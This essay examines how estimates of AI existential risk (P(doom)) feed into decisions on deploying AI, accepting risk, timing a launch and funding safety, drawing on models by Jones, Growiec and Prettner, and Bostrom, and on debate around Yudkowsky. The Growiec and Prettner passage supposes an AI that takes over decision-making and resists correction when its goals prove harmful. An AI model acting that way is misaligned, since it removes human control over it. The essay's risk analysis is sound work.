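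Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, which *American Economic Review: Insights* published in 2024, works out how long a society should use a dangerous AI. Jones, an economist at Stanford, supposes that the AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year, and that each year of use carries a fixed chance $\delta$ of ending human existence. His risk is a yearly rate, and it is conditional on using the AI, because the danger stops when people switch it off. After $T$ years of use, the total risk is $1-e^{-\delta T}$. Using the AI a little longer is worthwhile as long as

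$$\delta\,v(c)\le g,$$

where $g$ is the growth rate and $v(c)$ is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts $v$ at about 6 for the United States today, since a year of life is worth around $250,000 and a person consumes around $40,000 a year. With 10% growth, a society at that level should never start if the risk is above about 1.7% a year.

As people get richer, a year of life becomes worth more to them, so at some point they should stop using the AI. At a risk of 1% a year, they should stop when a year of life is worth ten years of consumption. With logarithmic utility, in which every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, they reach that point after 40 years, when consumption has risen 55-fold and the total risk has reached one in three. If extra consumption loses its value faster (a risk-aversion coefficient of 2), they should stop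 after 4.5 years, with a total risk of 4%. At a risk of 2% a year, they should not use the AI at all under either assumption. Jones calls both annual risk figures "completely made up".

To use a published P(doom) in this model, you have to decide how the risk is spread over time. If use starts in 2040, a 10% risk by 2100 comes to about 0.18% a year when spread evenly over the 60 years, which is well under the limit. If all the risk falls within the first five years, as Daniel expects, it comes to 2.1% a year, which is over the limit. But "never start" would be the wrong advice for Daniel, because he thinks the danger ends after five years while the growth continues. With logarithmic utility, a single 10% risk is worth taking if the growth lasts seven years or more. Jones's rule suits a state risk and can mislead someone who thinks AI is a transition risk.

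Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, use both unconditional and conditional risks. They first divide an unconditional P(doom) into four steps. Transformative AI, which they define as AI that does every economically valuable task better than humans, arrives within a set period ($p_1$). It takes over decision-making ($p_2$). Its goals are misaligned from the start ($p_3$), or they are good at first but it resists correction when they later prove harmful ($p_4$). In the last two cases, humanity dies out or permanently loses power, so

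$$P(\text{doom})=p_1p_2\left[p_3+(1-p_3)p_4\right].$$

Growiec and Prettner then ask how much risk of extinction a planner acting for everyone should accept in return for faster growth. Their calculation begins at the moment of takeover, so the limit it sets applies to risk conditional on the first two steps. The bracketed part of the formula gives the total risk from that point. The table shows how much this can differ from the overall figure, using inputs they made up to match well-known estimates. They warn readers not to attribute these inputs to the people named.

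| Estimate matched | AI arrives | It takes over, if so | Overall P(doom) | P(doom) given takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, 10–25% | 100% | 30% | 20% | 65% |
| Musk, 10–20% | 100% | 80% | 15% | 19% |
| Superforecasters, 0.38% | 20% | 10% | 0.38% | 19% |
| LeCun, below 0.01% | 50% | 1% | 0.01% | 2% |

On these inputs, Musk's overall figure is 40 times the superforecasters', but their estimates of what happens after a takeover are the same. With 30% growth, a 3% discount rate and a risk-aversion coefficient of 1.5, the planner should accept at most a 0.28% chance of extinction at takeover. (One passage of the April 2026 version gives 0.0028%, but its table and discussion support 0.28%.) In LeCun's row, the chance of immediate misalignment after a takeover is 1%, more than three times the 0.28% limit, even though his overall figure is 0.01%.

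Growiec and Prettner also vary when the danger comes. The same planner should accept a 1.2% chance of extinction fifty years after takeover, because at a 3% discount rate losses that far off count for less than a quarter as much as immediate ones. Even certain extinction would be acceptable if it came at least 196 years after takeover. If the yearly risk instead rises as consumption grows, the planner should accept it only if it levels off at no more than about 0.009%. These answers depend heavily on preferences, so two people who agree on every probability could still disagree about whether to build. For a one-off risk at takeover, the limit is 45% with logarithmic utility and about 0.001% with a risk-aversion coefficient of 2.

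### When to launch it

In Jones's paper, large risks are easier to justify if AI also lowers death rates, because extra years of life lose value more slowly than extra consumption. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, builds his whole argument on longer lives. He considers only the interests of people alive now, who have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence cut death rates to those of healthy 20-year-olds, they could expect to live about 1,400 years. Launching at once would then raise their life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97%, because 3% of 1,400 is about 40.

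The real choice also includes waiting, so Bostrom makes the risk depend on the launch date. It is a one-off risk, incurred at launch and conditional on launching. It starts at $p_0$ and falls at a rate $r$ as safety research advances, so a launch after $t$ years carries a risk of $p_0e^{-rt}$. Waiting costs lives, because people keep dying at a yearly rate of $m_0$ (1 in 40) instead of $m_1$ (1 in 1,400). The best waiting time is

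$$t^*=\frac{1}{r}\ln\frac{p_0(m_0+r)}{m_0-m_1},$$

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. If research cuts the risk by a tenth each year, people should launch once it has fallen to about 19%. Starting from 50%, that takes a little over nine years, and starting from 20% it takes eight months. If research cuts the risk by only a hundredth each year, they should launch at once at any starting risk below 69%, because waiting achieves so little.

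The decision about when to launch depends on a series of conditional figures, one for each launch date. Lifland's table gives the risks he would infer on learning when AGI had arrived. They fall from 60% for the late 2020s to 50% for 2040 to 2060, which is less than one percentage point a year, and in Bostrom's basic model such a slow fall would favour launching immediately. But Bostrom's model needs the risk after a deliberate delay. That risk might fall faster, because people who chose to wait for the sake of safety might use the time better than people who were merely slow.

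Bostrom expects safety work to go fastest once researchers have a finished system to study. In many of his scenarios, the best course is to reach that point quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before full deployment. In his model of safety tests, the system's risk is equally likely to be any of seven values from 1% to 99%, and its chance of failing a test equals that risk. The average risk is 50% before testing, about 20% after a single pass, and about 80% after a single failure. In this version nobody can sensibly fix a launch date in advance, because the date should depend on the risk estimate after testing.

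Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, reads Bostrom's paper as a case for accelerating AI, which he calls "abhorrent" in the present circumstances. Bostrom says his models do not by themselves support any policy, and lists many ways a pause could go wrong. When he posted the paper on a forum, he advised readers not to fixate on the numbers and said he had left out the analysis of which timing would minimise existential risk.

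With the same risk estimates, how long to wait before deploying advanced AI depends on whose lives count. Suppose a planner cares only about whether humanity survives, and that the risk of extinction from other causes is 0.1% a year, the Stern Review's figure. She should keep waiting while another year of research improves humanity's chances by more than those other risks reduce them. If the risk from AI starts at 50% and falls by a tenth of its current level each year, she should wait about 38 years, until it is just under 1%. Someone concerned only for the lives of people alive now should wait about nine years.

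### What to expect in a lifetime

People planning their own lives need an unconditional figure with a date. A 45-year-old woman deciding how much to save might expect her retirement to last until about 2065. On Farah's beliefs, the chance of an AI catastrophe by then is about 11%. Farah's 20% would be too high for her, because AGI may not arrive in time to affect her. For a child born this year, who would be 74 in 2100, "by 2100" is about the right horizon, and Farah's figure is just under 16%. For both of them, the chance of living to see a catastrophe is a little lower than these figures, because they might die of something else first.

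This kind of figure should include everything the forecaster expects other people to do, such as passing laws, banning research or solving alignment. Including those actions made the adviser's 4% useless to the minister, but the saver can't change them, so she should take them into account.

Existential catastrophe may also be the wrong outcome for her to ask about. The term excludes a disaster that killed a tenth of humanity, which would ruin her plans, and might include a permanent loss of human control that didn't affect her pension for years. She would do better to ask about the chance that AI kills her or wrecks the economy by 2065.

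### What to spend on safety this decade

The funder wants to know how much safety work to pay for in the ten years to the end of 2036. An estimate of catastrophe by 2036 is too narrow for this. If developers build AGI in 2034 with goals that nobody can correct afterwards, and the catastrophe follows in 2042, the estimate excludes it, even though safety work funded before 2034 could have helped. An estimate with no deadline is too broad, since later budgets can cover much of the danger from an AGI built in 2080.

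Suppose Farah gives AGI a 15% chance of arriving by the end of 2036, a little less than her 20% for 2039. If she spreads arrival dates and dangers evenly, three figures follow:

| Risk | Farah's figure |
|---|---|
| Catastrophe happens by 2036 | 1.5% |
| Catastrophe follows from AGI built by 2036 | 3% |
| Catastrophe follows from AGI built by 2100 | 16% |

The 3% is the most useful starting point, though it is probably too low, because some research done now will still be useful if AGI comes later. The funder also needs to know how much of this risk the money would remove. A programme that cut the risk by a tenth would lower it by 0.3 percentage points, and one that barely reduced it would be a waste of money however high P(doom) was.

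Growiec and Prettner calculate how much the planner would pay to remove the risk completely. Even with logarithmic utility, which makes the planner far more tolerant of risk than a coefficient of 1.5 does, the planner would pay 87.5% of all consumption every year, forever, to remove a 10% risk of extinction at takeover. In the LeCun row of the table, the planner would pay at least 10% a year. They compare this with the roughly $50 million spent worldwide in 2020 on reducing catastrophic risks from AI, and conclude that society spends far too little.

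The conclusion is plausible, but Growiec and Prettner's percentages can't be used as a budget for the next ten years. The payments begin at takeover, so the calculation leaves out the chance that there is no takeover. In the LeCun row that chance is 99.5%, and allowing for it cuts the 10% to roughly 0.05% of consumption, which would still be tens of billions of dollars a year worldwide. The payments are also for eliminating the risk entirely, which nobody can guarantee. Growiec and Prettner do not estimate how much risk a given sum would remove, which is what the funder most needs to know.

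A question that Rob Bensinger put to about 117 people working on AI risk in 2021 comes closer. He asked how likely it was that the future would lose much of its value because humanity had not done enough technical safety research. Unlike P(doom), the answer excludes catastrophes that no amount of research could have prevented. The funder still can't learn from it how much research would be enough.

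### One number, two numbers or a policy

Yudkowsky thinks people should stop trading P(doom) figures. His thread, recorded in *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"*, says he spent two decades telling people to stop swapping dates for AGI at parties, only for them to start swapping P(doom) instead. He has five objections:

- An estimate should be conditional on what people do.
- People with the same number may have completely different ideas of how things work.
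- Forcing rough intuitions into numbers may distort them.
- Most people have no training in stating probabilities that match reality.
- The number works socially like an astrological sign.

The first objection holds for decisions such as the minister's, but not for the saver, who controls nothing and only wants a forecast. The third and fourth apply just as much to the action-conditional estimates he asks for, which may even be harder to give because each course of action needs a separate judgement. This may be why he suggests a question that doesn't call for a number: "What is the minimum necessary and sufficient policy that you think would prevent extinction?"

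People who give the same 20% estimate can still disagree about policy. One commenter on the post would want a permanent global halt, enforced by a treaty between the United States and China, if AGI needed far larger training runs than today's. If a run costing under $50 million were enough, the commenter feared that no policy would work. Somebody else might say that no policy is needed.

Other commenters pointed out that the question is vague about who would carry out the policy, and that several measures might be sufficient together though none is alone. One asked whether "prevent" meant a 50%, 10%, 1% or 0% chance of extinction. To make the question more precise, one suggested asking for a policy after which nobody need fear losing control to AGI "this century", and another suggested a policy that brings the risk down to about that of nuclear war. The question therefore needs a time window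 and a risk threshold, details that P(doom) figures also leave out. It is still a good way to find out what people think should happen, but people can't compare their answers until they agree on both.

The post's author instead wants at least two numbers. The first is the risk from superintelligence if it is built soon with present techniques, which is useful for deciding whether to build it now. The second is the risk with everything considered, which is useful to the saver. One commenter worried that people would quote the first number as a forecast, which is reasonable because a newspaper headline in 2023 dropped the time frame from Christiano's 50% estimate.

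The same commenter's other objection, that techniques will have changed by the time anyone builds superintelligence, is strongest for long-lasting decisions. A ban on building superintelligence this year should be based on the risk with this year's techniques. A ban lasting until 2040 should be based on the risk with the techniques developers would otherwise be using by then, which requires a third estimate. Someone might put the risk at 70% with present techniques, 35% with whatever techniques developers are using when they build it, and 15% overall. If all of the danger comes from superintelligence, dividing 15 by 35 gives this person's estimate of the chance that anyone will build it, about 43%.

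Another commenter defended asking for a single overall probability of AI takeover, and thought it would be "crazy" never to give one when discussing the risk. Takeover is a narrower event than "doom", which King found people using in about fifteen different senses. The commenter still considered dates for AGI more useful, because they bear more directly on decisions. In practice, the commenter mostly valued estimates of how likely a bad outcome is given certain facts about misalignment and a certain strategy for reducing the risk. An overall figure combines those estimates, which is enough for somebody who only wants a forecast, but somebody choosing between strategies needs them separately.

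The dispute is partly about whether people should state numbers they don't trust. Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, refused to give an interviewer his P(doom) because he was not confident in it and thought that asking for offhand numbers makes them seem more important than they are. The post favors a range, such as "somewhere between X and Y", over words like "probably", which people understand differently. A range suits a forecast, but it can hide what matters for a decision. Somebody unsure how large the risk is might put it at 10–50% without a ten-year halt and 5–25% with one. The ranges overlap, yet that person may be confident that a halt would halve the risk, which is what a government considering one needs to know.
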